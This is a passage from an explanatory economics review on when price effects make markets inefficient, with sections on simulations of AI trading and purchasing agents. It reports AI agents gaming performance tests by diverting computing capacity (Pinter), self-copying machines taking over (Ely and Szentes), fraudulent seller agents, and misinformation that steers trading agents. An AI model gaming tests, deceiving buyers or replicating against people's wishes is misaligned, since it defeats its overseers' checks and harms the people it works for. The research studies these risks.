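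Lanteri and Rampini prove that, in a steady state, a rise in the price of old machines harms their buyers more than it helps firms that borrow against new machines. Every machine sold as old was once bought as new, so the two groups deal in the same number of machines. But the buyers of old machines need money more, and they pay the full price increase, while the borrowers can raise only a fraction of it in extra credit.

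In a larger model fitted to US firms, the distributive externality is about 2.3 times as large as the collateral one. In the model, a tenth of firms close each year, and new ones start with about 9% of the capital that a productive firm would ideally have. Firms can borrow up to half the resale value of their machines.

| Relative to an economy without financial frictions | Market | Constrained optimum |
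|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.899 | 0.973 |
| Consumption | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| Price of old machines | 1.010 | 0.183 |

The planner recovers about three-quarters of the lost consumption without giving anyone access to more credit. Among the wheat and bean growers, coordination recovered only a tenth of their loss from the lack of insurance. The planner recovers more because she encourages so much investment in new machines that old ones later sell for scrap, at less than a fifth of their market price. A government seems unlikely to do this to the used-truck market, so the 5% gain in consumption is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.

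The model also makes individual losses easy to ignore, because one household owns all the firms and a buyer's gain cancels a seller's loss. If each firm had its own owner, every principal would be better off only if those selling old trucks when the price collapsed were compensated.

The direction of the result holds under different assumptions, but its size varies. The distributive externality is still 45% larger than the collateral one if firms can borrow three-quarters of the resale value, and more than twice as large if firms' productivity never changes. Lanteri and Rampini note that the direction may reverse, making the resale price too low, if lenders accept new machines as security much more readily than old ones, if owners are very impatient, or if firms cannot save enough for when they will need money.

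They do not model recessions, and they note that the balance may be different in one. Among the haulage firms, for example, those short of money in a normal year are mostly new firms buying used trucks, and a lower price would help them. In a slump, the established firms selling those trucks are short of money too. Used trucks can then be too expensive in most years and too cheap in the worst ones, so a policy that always pushed the price in one direction would sometimes do harm.

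### Insurance that firms could buy but don't

Complete insurance removes the distributive externality in Dávila and Korinek's fire-sale example. *Risk-Sharing Externalities* (Bocola and Lorenzoni, 2023) shows that complete insurance may not be enough if borrowing limits still bind afterwards.

The model has consumers who work and lend, and entrepreneurs who stand for banks and the firms they finance. Entrepreneurs can promise lenders any repayment in each state, and promising a small one in a crisis amounts to buying insurance from them. But when entrepreneurs lose money in a crisis, they hire fewer people and wages fall. Consumers are then poor too, so they charge a lot for the insurance and entrepreneurs buy less of it. The less they buy, the further wages fall in a crisis, which makes the insurance even more expensive.

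The inefficiency arises because a consumer who demands full repayment in a crisis ignores the effect on everyone's wages, not because a high price for insurance is inefficient in itself. If repayments were smaller, entrepreneurs would have more money in the crisis, and wages would be higher in the years after it. Entrepreneurs at their borrowing limit value money during the crisis much more than money later, so they would gain more from smaller repayments than they would lose by paying higher wages. The insurance market makes consumers and entrepreneurs value money equally in the crisis, but the borrowing limit prevents this in the following years, when wages respond.

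In the calibrated model, a normal quarter has a 1% chance of turning into a crisis that destroys 7.5% of the capital stock. Entrepreneurs start with assets worth about four times their own money. With consumers who strongly dislike risk, the average results on impact are as follows.

| | Fall in output | Fall in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 9.99% | 11.16% |
| Planner's optimum | 4.06% | 2.36% |
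| No financial frictions | 3.77% | 1.89% |

The planner achieves this with a charge of about 19% on debt due in a crisis, no charge on debt due in normal times, and a small subsidy for investment. A uniform charge on all debt would achieve almost nothing, because entrepreneurs would mainly cut the debt due in normal times.

These figures depend heavily on how much consumers dislike risk. The table uses a coefficient of risk aversion of 10, the top of the range that Bocola and Lorenzoni consider. With a coefficient of 5, output in the market falls by 6.80%. With a coefficient of 1, insurance is cheap and entrepreneurs buy a lot of it, so output falls by 3.63%, about as much as it would without any financial frictions. Firms have access to insurance in all these cases, so an observer would learn more from its price than from its availability. With a coefficient of 5, protection against a crisis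 costs 20% more than its expected payout, but it would cost only 3% more if wages did not depend on the entrepreneurs' losses.

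## Hidden quality and hidden effort

In the models so far, traders know what they are buying. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that a competitive market can also waste resources because buyers cannot see the quality of what is on sale, or because insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. This can happen even if money is worth the same to everyone and nobody faces a borrowing limit. Hidden information also helps explain why some kinds of insurance are unavailable.

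### A tax that leaves money over

Greenwald and Stiglitz test a market by asking whether a government could introduce a small tax or subsidy, compensate every household so that it is exactly as well off as before, and have money left over. If so, the market outcome is not constrained efficient, because the leftover money could make someone better off. If no such tax or subsidy exists, the outcome may still be inefficient, since a quota might work where a tax or subsidy fails.

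Most effects of a small tax cancel by the same two steps as in the usual argument about price changes. The government can also hand back the tax that households pay. What remains is

dR/dt = Σ_f (∂π_f/∂z)(dz/dt) − Σ_h (∂E_h/∂z)(dz/dt),

where R is the money left over, t is the tax, π_f is the profit of firm f, and E_h is what household h must spend to stay as well off as before. The letter z stands for anything besides current prices that traders take as given but jointly determine. It could be the average quality of the goods on sale, the average care that insured people take, or the time it takes to find a job.

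The formula gives zero if taxes do not change z, if nobody cares about z, or if the gains and losses from a change in z happen to balance. In every other case, either a small tax or a small subsidy will leave a surplus.

Missing insurance fits the same scheme. Greenwald and Stiglitz compare saving for an uncertain future to buying a lottery ticket. Next year's prices determine what the ticket is worth in each state of the world, and those prices depend on what everyone else does, so they serve as z.

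### Sound trucks and worn trucks

When sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average, the price affects which goods come to market. Economists call this *adverse selection*. A used-truck market with invented numbers shows how it produces waste.

A sound truck is worth 100 to a buyer and a worn one 40. Each owner has a faithful agent that knows the truck's condition. The buyers' agents cannot tell sound trucks from worn ones, so they pay the average value of the trucks on sale. The 100 worn trucks are useless to their owners, who will sell at any price. The 160 owners of sound trucks have valuations spread evenly from 20 to 100, and each sells if the price is higher than their own valuation.

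The market settles at a price of 70. At that price 100 owners of sound trucks sell, so half the trucks on sale are sound and the average truck is worth 70, as buyers expected. The other 60 sound trucks stay with their owners, although each is worth 100 to a buyer and less than that to its owner.

Now suppose the government pays sellers a subsidy of 0.70 per truck.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.70 |
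|---|---|---|
| Sound trucks sold | 100 | 102 |
| Worn trucks sold | 100 | 100 |
| Average value, and price buyers pay | 70.00 | 70.30 |
| What a seller receives | 70.00 | 71.00 |

Sellers gain 201 in total, and the subsidy costs 142. Buyers pay a little more for trucks that are worth more by the same amount, so the net gain is 59.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's formula gives the same answer with less work. The average value rises by 0.297, which comes to 59 across 200 trucks. This calculation can leave out what the trucks were worth to the two additional sellers, about 70 each, because the price covered that loss and their agents had already compared the two. Greenwald and Stiglitz were surprised that their rule was so simple. Any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial under the rule, and nobody has to work out what the better goods were worth to their sellers. To apply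 it, a government would only need to inspect a random sample of trucks.

One more sound truck raises the average by about 0.15, so the sellers of the other 200 trucks receive about 30 more between them. Buyers pay that 30 but get better trucks for it. In the usual argument, they would simply lose the 30, which would cancel the sellers' gain. When an owner is deciding whether to sell, the owner's agent ignores the 30 because it would go to other sellers.

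A larger market does not solve this problem, because the total effect of one trader's choice does not shrink as the economy grows. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove this in an appendix. With ten times as many trucks, one more sound truck raises the average by a tenth as much, but that increase applies to ten times as many sales.

Whether a subsidy helps depends on how a higher price changes average quality. In this example a higher price attracts only sound trucks. If it attracted more worn trucks than sound ones, it would lower average quality, and a small tax would help instead. Greenwald and Stiglitz describe firms that hire workers without knowing who is able. A small wage subsidy improves the pool of workers if able workers respond more strongly to pay than others do.

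### Too little care

Insurance creates a similar problem with effort. If a haulage firm bears only part of the cost of an accident, its agent will spend less on preventing accidents than it would without insurance. This is *moral hazard*, and it arises because the agent faithfully does what the firm itself would do.

The fact that people take too little care does not by itself show constrained inefficiency, since a planner cannot see how careful they are either. But Arnott and Stiglitz (1986), in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, point out that a government can still change the prices of goods linked to care. For example, it can subsidise fire extinguishers and tax alcohol.

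Suppose an accident costs 100 and insurance pays 80. A small subsidy for better brakes leads every firm to reduce its risk of an accident by one percentage point. The average payout falls by 0.8 per firm, and competition among insurers passes this on in lower premiums. The firm's own costs and benefits, including the 20 it pays after an accident, hardly change on balance, because its agent had already chosen the best amount of braking power at the old price. The net gain is therefore about 0.8 per firm. No firm would have obtained it alone, since premiums depend on the average care of all firms. *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation* (Stiglitz and Kosenko, 2024) gives the example of smokers, who assume that their own smoking doesn't affect health insurance premiums, although premiums rise when everybody smokes.

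The subsidy also encourages firms to buy brakes that cost more to make than they are worth. This loss is negligible for a very small subsidy but grows with the subsidy's size, and the best subsidy balances it against the benefit. A product's name is also a poor guide to whether the government should subsidize it. Arnott and Stiglitz suggest that a safer car might make its driver so complacent that accidents become more frequent, in which case the government should tax it.

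In an economy with only one good, a government has no relative prices to change. Earlier economists had studied insurance in such an economy and concluded that moral hazard did not make markets constrained inefficient. Diamond's result for the stock market also assumed a single good.

Other economists dispute how widely the argument applies. Acemoglu and Simsek (2010), in *Moral Hazard and Efficiency in General Equilibrium with Anonymous Trading*, describe the claim that markets with hidden information are always or typically inefficient as a "folk theorem". They study firms that offer contracts to workers whose effort is hidden. Employers can observe how much a worker spends on broad groups of goods, such as holidays, but not what she buys within each group. Acemoglu and Simsek prove that this market is constrained efficient if working harder does not change how people divide their spending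 within a group. Most preferences used in applied work meet this condition. If real preferences nearly meet it, the inefficiency is small.

Televisions, for example, tempt people away from work, which might be a reason to tax them. Acemoglu and Simsek reply that employers already deal with this temptation by requiring workers to come to the office.

Their proof does not cover brakes or fire extinguishers. In their model, only effort affects how likely each outcome is, whereas brakes prevent accidents directly. The case for a subsidy is therefore stronger for goods that prevent losses than for goods that only affect how willing people are to make an effort. Even for brakes, Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that commodity taxes cannot help if insurers observe every relevant purchase and set premiums accordingly. In *Information and Economic Efficiency*, Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz also attribute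 the disagreement in the wider literature to different assumptions.

### Why some insurance is never sold

Insurers often turn people away instead of charging them more. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, gives the example of people who have had a stroke and cannot buy long-term care insurance. He cites a 1995 estimate that 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds were ineligible to buy this insurance individually, and asks whether private information could explain these rejections.

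Suppose haulage firms fall into five groups of equal size. Each firm in the first group expects to lose 100 a year to breakdowns, each in the second 200, and so on up to 500 in the fifth. Each firm would pay up to 10% more than its expected loss for full insurance, but insurers cannot tell which group a firm belongs to.

- At a price of 300, the average loss, firms in the two safest groups do not buy.
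- The remaining firms lose 400 on average. At that price, firms that expect to lose 300 drop out, because they would pay at most 330.
- The last two groups lose 450 on average, and firms that expect to lose 400 would pay at most 440.

Only the riskiest fifth of firms still buy insurance, at a price of 500. The rest go uninsured, although each would pay more than the cost of insuring it.

Acemoglu and Simsek consider private information arguably the most important reason for missing markets, but it cannot explain all of them. A seller does not need to know anything about a haulage firm to offer it a contract that pays whenever published freight rates fall below some level. If haulage firms cannot buy such a contract, there must be another reason, perhaps the cost of running the market or the risk that sellers might not pay.

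None of these papers considers AI agents, but we can reasonably infer that faithfulness to a principal will not by itself remove the problem. An agent has no duty to its principal to reveal information that would harm that principal. If a firm would keep quiet about a worn gearbox or a poor safety record, so will its faithful agent. Agents could worsen the problem if they learn more about their principals' trucks and risks than anyone else can check.

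This inference is weaker where sellers can prove what they know. Stiglitz and Kosenko explain that if proof costs nothing, owners of the best goods will provide it. Buyers then think less of the remaining goods, so owners of the next best have a reason to provide proof too, and this continues until only the worst are left. If an agent stays silent about a worn truck, buyers can then infer that the truck is in poor condition. Disclosure laws can also require sellers to reveal what they would otherwise have reason to hide.

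If proof is costly, though, it can do more harm than good. Suppose a reliable inspection costs 25 in the truck market. The owner of a sound truck can have it inspected, sell it for 100 and keep 75, which is better than 70. All sellers of sound trucks will therefore pay for inspections, and worn trucks will sell for 40. The higher return brings ten more sound trucks to market, which adds 275 to the gains from trade, but the inspections cost 2,750. Inspections would increase the total gains only if they cost less than about 6 each, yet owners will pay for them at any cost up to 30.

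If an inspection costs between 30 and 60, the market can settle with or without inspections. At a cost of 40, for example, the owner of a sound truck keeps 60 with inspections and 70 without them, while the owner of a worn truck gets 40 with inspections and 70 without them. Stiglitz and Kosenko describe the same possibility among workers who can certify their ability.

AI agents that make verification cheaper might therefore add to the waste before they reduce it. In a related result, Greenwald and Stiglitz find that a small tax that discourages education is beneficial if the education only shows employers who is able and ability is equally useful in every job.

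### Taxes that treat everyone alike

*Markets and contracts* (Bisin, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2011) proves a general version of Greenwald and Stiglitz's claim. In the paper's model, a contract leaves the seller some choice about what to deliver, such as good or poor corn, and each buyer receives the average of what all sellers deliver. The model can represent hidden quality, hidden effort and default, but the efficiency theorem covers only hidden quality.

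Under the theorem's conditions, nearly every such market is constrained inefficient, and a government can make everyone better off with taxes or subsidies on contracts and an equal payment to each person. The taxes are linear, so the rate does not depend on how much someone trades. They are anonymous, so the government does not need to know who is trading or what kind of goods each person has.

The conditions are demanding because they require more kinds of contract than people, more than twice as many goods as contracts, and enough variety in what sellers deliver. A market with thousands of traders would fail the first condition, but this matters less if the traders fall into a few types, as with the 1986 theorem on missing insurance.

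The truck market shows why a government needs so many different taxes. The subsidy costs 142, or about 0.55 for each of the 260 owners if they share it equally. Most sellers come out ahead, but the 58 owners who keep their sound trucks pay 0.55 and receive nothing. The government cannot exempt them because it does not know who they are. It also cannot charge sellers for each truck sold, because that would undo the subsidy.

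Greenwald and Stiglitz propose adjusting the taxes on other goods that the different groups buy in different amounts. This generally works if there are more taxable goods than groups and the government knows what each group is like, even if it cannot tell who belongs to which. They acknowledge that this approach takes far more information than paying compensation directly.

They also acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore the politics of enacting such taxes, and that critics may say they have not shown an improvement to be "actually possible". This objection matters for policy, but it does not affect their finding about the market, which requires only that a better outcome be feasible with the information available. Owners of worn trucks collect almost half of what sellers gain from the subsidy while adding nothing to the quality of the trucks on sale. They would have reason to lobby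 for a subsidy even in a market where it lowered average quality, and the owners the government ought to compensate might receive nothing.

Choosing the right tax is even harder when several information problems occur together. Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that their simple rules would then no longer hold, though they think a government could sometimes judge a tax by its largest effect. For example, a government might need to know only how a tax on alcohol changes the number of accidents.

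## What models and simulations of AI agents have found

Economists studied when price effects cause waste with people and firms in mind. Researchers have since put AI agents into economic models and simulated markets, many of which perform badly. A bad result is evidence of the haulage firms' problem only if the agents serve their principals well, no single agent can move prices, and the comparison counts everyone who trades. Most of these studies meet only some of these conditions, often because the researchers were studying a different question.

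### Computing capacity that agents divert

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compares a market of AI agents with a planner who faces the same limits as private owners. In the model, each firm's agent divides the firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming performance tests. The agent's objective includes its test score as well as the firm's profit, so it is not faithful. Owners know this and choose how much capacity to install, but neither they nor the planner can control how the agent uses it. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely.

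In an economy with one industry, firms install too much capacity. Starting from the market outcome, the effect on welfare of one more unit of capacity in every firm is

P + F + R,

and all three terms are negative.

P is the price effect. When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then brings in less profit, so agents divert more. An owner ignores this because one firm's hiring does not change the wage. If agents divert a tenth of their capacity and the other numbers come from one of Pinter's examples, the paper's formulas imply that an owner who expands alone can expect the agent to put 87% of the new capacity to useful work. The share is 85% if every firm expands.

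The effects F and R both come from the common loss. When the risk of this loss rises, profit becomes less attractive to an agent relative to its test score, which the loss doesn't affect, so agents divert even more (F). The loss also becomes more likely (R). In one numerical example, the three effects together lead firms to install 16% more capacity than is best.

The higher wage itself only transfers money from owners to workers, as in the usual argument about price effects, but it also causes extra diversion, which makes P a real cost. The problem resembles moral hazard in insurance, because a price affects behaviour that nobody can control directly. Households in Pinter's model can trade claims on both outcomes, with and without the loss, and nobody faces a borrowing limit, so neither of Dávila and Korinek's two channels operates. If owners could prevent diversion, all three terms would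 vanish and firms would install the right amount, so price effects cause waste in this model only when agents are unfaithful.

P also depends on timing. It disappears if firms have to hire their workers before the agents decide how to use the capacity, but F and R remain.

In Pinter's model, owners may even spend too much on verification, such as hidden tests, which weakens an agent's incentive to pursue its score. Without the common risk, they would buy slightly too much, because when every firm verifies more, useful production grows, wages rise and each owner earns less from the improvement than it expected. With the common risk, verification also protects everyone from the loss, so owners could buy either too much or too little. Moving a little spending from capacity to verification does raise welfare, however.

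With two industries, adding capacity can raise welfare instead of lowering it. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want the two together. If device firms install more capacity, they make more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive. Useful work on software then pays better, so software agents divert less of their capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. One more unit of software capacity lowers welfare by 0.066, but one more unit of device capacity raises it by 0.011, and about 94% of that gain comes from the price effect.

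A charge on capacity can therefore help or harm depending on which industry pays it. The table shows the effect of a small charge, per unit charged.

| Change in | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

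The charge on devices does harm because it holds back the industry whose growth keeps the software agents at work. A common charge on both industries still helps in all 27 variants that Pinter tried, but the gains are small. Setting it at 10% of the average marginal installation cost yields a gain worth 0.047% of consumption. Expanding device capacity raises welfare in 25 of the 27 variants. It fails to do so when consumers can easily substitute devices for software, because software prices then rise too little to change what the agents do.

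The model is not based on data. To gauge realistic values, Pinter asked four language models for estimates, and their central answers implied little diversion. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical industry, so they are weak evidence of how much real agents divert.

### Buyers' agents that make mistakes

Unfaithful agents can also benefit other people through prices. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies advertising that raises what people will pay for a monopolist's product. Hadfield and Koh apply the result to AI agents that buy on people's behalf and misjudge what those people want.

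Suppose people value a product at anything from 0 to 1, in equal numbers, and it costs nothing to make. If their agents are faithful, the monopolist charges 0.50, sells to half of them and earns 0.25 per head of population. Now suppose that the agents of people who value the product at between 0.07 and 0.27 are too keen and will pay 0.27. By charging 0.27, the monopolist can sell to 93% of people and still earn 0.25. Judged by what the product is really worth to them, buyers' total gain rises from 0.125 to 0.247 per head. The people with overeager agents lose 0.019 in total, but the others gain far more from the lower price. (The price of 0.27 is Dai and Koh's figure for the advertising plan that is best for consumers. The split between buyers is a new calculation and leaves out the cost of advertising.)

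No consumer would choose an overeager agent for herself, so consumers end up with faithful agents and a price they could jointly improve on. This resembles the haulage firms' problem, but here the premise of price-taking fails because the monopolist sets the price. Missing insurance and credit play no part. The benefit also depends on who steers the agents' mistakes. If the monopolist does, the price rises to about 0.82. Dai and Koh find that a ban or a tax on targeted advertising can reduce this harm but cannot make consumers better off than they would be without advertising, though more finely designed limits can.

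Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can reliably tell which ones. Those machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme case of hidden quality, and the harm again comes from machines that do not do what people want.

Perrier asks what must be true for a market with AI delegates to be efficient. Part of the answer concerns agents that delegate to other agents. Suppose a firm values a trade at 10, its agent values it at 12, and that agent's own delegate values it at 9. The first agent's valuation is 2 above the firm's, and the second's is 3 below the first's. The theorem requires the firm to bear the cost of only the overall gap of −1, so errors along a chain of agents may cancel.

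Perrier also adds rights over decisions to the things that markets or rules must allocate. The theorem compares outcomes under the same institutions, so an outcome can count as efficient even if different rules on liability or verification would make everyone better off. It also still assumes complete markets, so it does not cover people who cannot buy insurance.

### Language models that trade alike

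Simulations can test whether actual language models behave as the theory assumes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They separated each model's trades into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they average out in a large market. If their average correlation is ρ, the variance of the average remainder among N traders is

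(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single model. The second part stays the same however many traders there are. Ross and colleagues put it at 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model.

More capable models had more similar remainders, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. A firm that switches to another company's model may therefore add little variety to the market. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only seven models. They form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

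Ross and colleagues then ran a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only language models trading, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

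Shared misinformation reversed this result. In every round, each agent read eight comments with the claim that its estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. Under this misinformation, price errors in markets with only language models were five to seven times as large as in markets with random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

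Whether these agents were unfaithful is debatable, since a principal who had read the same comments might have wanted the same trades. Either way, the problem began with false information, which would have misled each principal even if nobody else had seen it. The experiment measures price errors and volatility, not welfare. Accurate prices do not make up for missing insurance, so the market's good performance without misinformation doesn't show that it was efficient.

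### Risk rules that sell at the same time

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates how the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured would affect a stock market. The simulation uses daily returns for twenty large US stocks from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the stocks, divides the client's money among them, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models.

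With today's concentration of chatbot users on one provider, the clients' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. The formula is

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)],

where h is the part of a view that is personal to the client (0.4), ρ is the part of the rest that all providers share (0.48), and H measures the concentration of providers (0.66).

These similar views hardly ever cause waves of selling across the whole market. An agent that dislikes one stock usually buys another, so shared views crowd clients into the same stocks. The market-wide selling comes from the agents' risk checks. Some agents cut their client's holdings when volatility rises, and some halve them when the client has lost 15%. A fall in the market can set off many of these rules at once.

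Kohli measures the damage by how far the agents push the market down over the worst 1% of five-day periods. This is at least 0.62% if agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. Automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month would do much less damage. The table shows the effect of several remedies when agents manage 5% of the market, with 95% intervals.

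| Remedy | Change in the agents' worst price impact | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Vary the risk rules between clients | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Limit agents' trading when they all trade heavily | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| The last three together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

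The best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. If every agent reacts to volatility, varying the rules reduces the impact by 65%, while slower trading reduces it by 19%. If every agent reacts to losses, slower trading reduces the impact by 34%, but varying the rules makes no clear difference.

Having more AI providers would still limit the damage if one provider's models started giving false advice, because the damage grows with that provider's share of clients. In the simulation, a bad signal from a provider with 80% of clients pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the signal came from one of ten equal-sized providers.

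Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. They would have deepened the 2020 fall by 8.58 percentage points, or by 2.52 points with the combined remedy. In 2008 they would have made the final low slightly shallower by selling early and buying back before the market reached bottom.

The simulation does not quite establish Kohli's claim that the risk rules are sensible for each client but fragile in the aggregate, which would resemble the haulage example. Spreading trades over five days raises clients' welfare by 0.40 percentage points a year when everyone does it. If a single client could gain as much by doing it alone, a faithful agent would already do so, and the original rule would just be a poor one. If a single client would lose by doing it alone, the original rule would be a true case of agents that serve their principals individually but harm them jointly.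 Distinguishing these cases requires changing one client's rule while the others keep theirs, as in the calculations for the wheat growers.

The welfare figures also leave out the investors on the other side of the trades, who appear only as a formula for how far prices move when agents trade. When the agents sell in a crash, somebody buys at a low price, so reducing the agents' price impact by 63% does not mean reducing waste by 63%. The model of ten allocators who crowd into the same asset leaves out these investors too. Kohli also notes that data on real agents' trading do not yet exist at the scale needed to check the simulation.

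### Auditing one strategy at a time

Regulators usually examine one firm or one algorithm at a time. *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) proposes a test that needs only a strategy's trades and the prices at the time, not its code. A strategy that tends to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall uses up liquidity, while one that does the opposite supplies it, making trading easier for others. The test uses the covariance between price changes and a strategy's positions to determine which of these it tends to do.

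The total loss from many trading strategies depends on how similar they are. Aldridge finds that the total loss from N perfectly correlated strategies grows with N², so a hundred copies of a strategy cause ten thousand times the loss of one. Each copy could look harmless when audited alone, because such an audit does not measure how closely its trades match those of other traders.

Aldridge uses US stock data from 2016 to 2025 to illustrate how correlation between institutions multiplies losses. For a hundred institutions, the multiplier rises from 18.8 in January and February 2020 to 32.7 in March and 60.0 from April to June. The multiplier is close to 1 + 99ρ, where ρ is the correlation between institutions. But ρ here is based on how closely stocks moved with the market, not on anyone's trading strategy. A pandemic can make stocks move together even if every investor uses a different method,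 so the figures are not evidence about AI traders.

The test has a deeper limitation as a measure of waste. Aldridge adds up all the traders' covariances and treats the market as efficient if the total is zero. In the paper's own example, Albert Kyle's 1985 model, the total is zero for any parameter values because every purchase is somebody's sale. The same is true of any market where all traders are counted and face the same prices, so a positive total means that at least one trader was left out. Even a market with no insurance would pass the test if every trader were counted.

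### Shops and used cars

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), language models run businesses. In the first market, five firms sell the same product for a simulated year. Each firm pays 1 per unit and 2 a day in overheads. Each customer looks at a few firms and buys from the cheapest.

When customers compared three firms in the same market, the bankruptcy rate depended on which model ran the firms. Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then charged 3.42 on average. Firms run by GPT 5.4 also cut prices below cost, and 67% went bankrupt. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at a price of 1.94, and none went bankrupt.

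Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. But when customers compared five firms instead of three, more than 65% of firms failed whichever model ran them, even when all five had the instruction. Each result comes from only three runs.

An owner would not want an agent to sell at a loss until the business closes, so these agents were not faithful to their owners. They were also not price-takers, since each chose its own price. The failures look like bad business decisions, and they provide little evidence about whether good decisions by individual agents would be wasteful collectively.

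Karten and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to score higher on economic alignment than all the larger models they tested, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a more efficient market. The score rewards stable prices, surviving firms, profits and fraud detection. In the price-setting market, it gives no direct weight to what customers gain, so a cartel with stable, high prices could score well.

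Their second market is closer to the theory of hidden quality. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, who see each car's description, price and seller reputation, but not its real condition. One dishonest principal secretly controls some of the seller identities, offers poor cars as good ones, and replaces any identity whose reputation gets too low. When three of the twelve sellers were false, fraud accounted for less than 5% of revenue. When nine were false, it accounted for 10% to 17%, and buyers made about six bids per round instead of ten.

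A dishonest seller's agent does what the seller wants, so making such agents more faithful would make things worse. When Karten and colleagues told the buyers' agents to check prices and reputations more carefully, the fraudsters' share of revenue fell by about 30% with six false sellers, and buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. The study measures buyers' gains in money, which improves on counting bankruptcies, but it does not compare the market with what a planner could achieve without knowing which cars are good.

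*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies expert sellers who know more than their customers. When agents met only once, the market often broke down. When they dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers cut prices and customers came back, which raised total income even though cheating was widespread. Customers' agents paid attention mostly to the price and did not use the markups to work out whether a seller had reason to cheat. The theory of hidden quality may therefore not apply directly to AI agents, because it assumes that buyers draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Rules that help human buyers also had much less certain effects on these agents.

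### Agents for separate principals

Some recent experiments give each agent its own user or firm, as in the haulage example. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), the closest to that example in spirit, places language models in a shared financial system where each decision changes conditions for the others. Nobody told the agents to destabilise the system, but choices that protected each of them repeatedly led to collective failures. The paper compares these failures with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

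A bank run and the haulage firms' borrowing need different remedies. A depositor who is sure that the others will keep their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so credible promises may be enough to stop a run. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* examines commitments of this kind. Promises between the haulage firms would have to be enforced, because a firm that is sure the others will borrow less still does best by borrowing the amount that suits it.

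Other experiments supply tools that could help test the theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has agents bargain over supply contracts and compares the results with what fully rational negotiators would do. The comparison shows whether an agent creates value, takes it from the other side, or destroys it by delaying or accepting a bad deal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares free negotiation between agents with centrally designed ways of matching people, so it tests different institutions on the same kind of agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers open-source software for markets in which agents act for both consumers and businesses. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users, cites Project Deal and Project Swap, two 2026 Anthropic experiments on agents that trade for people.

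### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have to measure how well off each principal is, leave out a market that the experimenter could later add, and compare the outcome with the best a planner could do without that market. Lee and Zeckhauser's wheat and bean growers would be a convenient place to start, because the theory gives exact predictions. The gain from coordination in their original example is probably too small to detect, but it is larger if each grower's better seed yields ten times as much as the worse one, instead of twice as much. The predictions below are new calculations for that case.

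| What the agents may do | Principal's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Plant and trade freely, without insurance | 2.109 |
| One agent follows the joint plan, and the others plant freely | 2.096 for that agent's principal |
| Every agent follows the joint plan | 2.128 |
| One agent plants freely, and the others follow the joint plan | 2.161 for that agent's principal |
| Plant freely and also trade insurance against the weather | 2.345 |

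Under the joint plan, each grower puts 78% of her land into the seed for her crop's better year, compared with 68% in the market. If the theory describes AI agents well, their results should show the same pattern as the table. The market would need many growers of each crop, so that no agent could profit by holding back its harvest to raise the price.

The experimenter would also have to separate the agents' mistakes from the price effects. An agent that divided its land equally between the two seeds would leave its principal 0.037 worse off, about twice what everyone gains from the joint plan. Such mistakes could therefore hide the price effects or look like them. One solution is to calculate the best planting plan at the prices each agent faced and count any shortfall from that plan as the agent's error. The remaining loss would come from the price effects, and better agents could not remove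 it.

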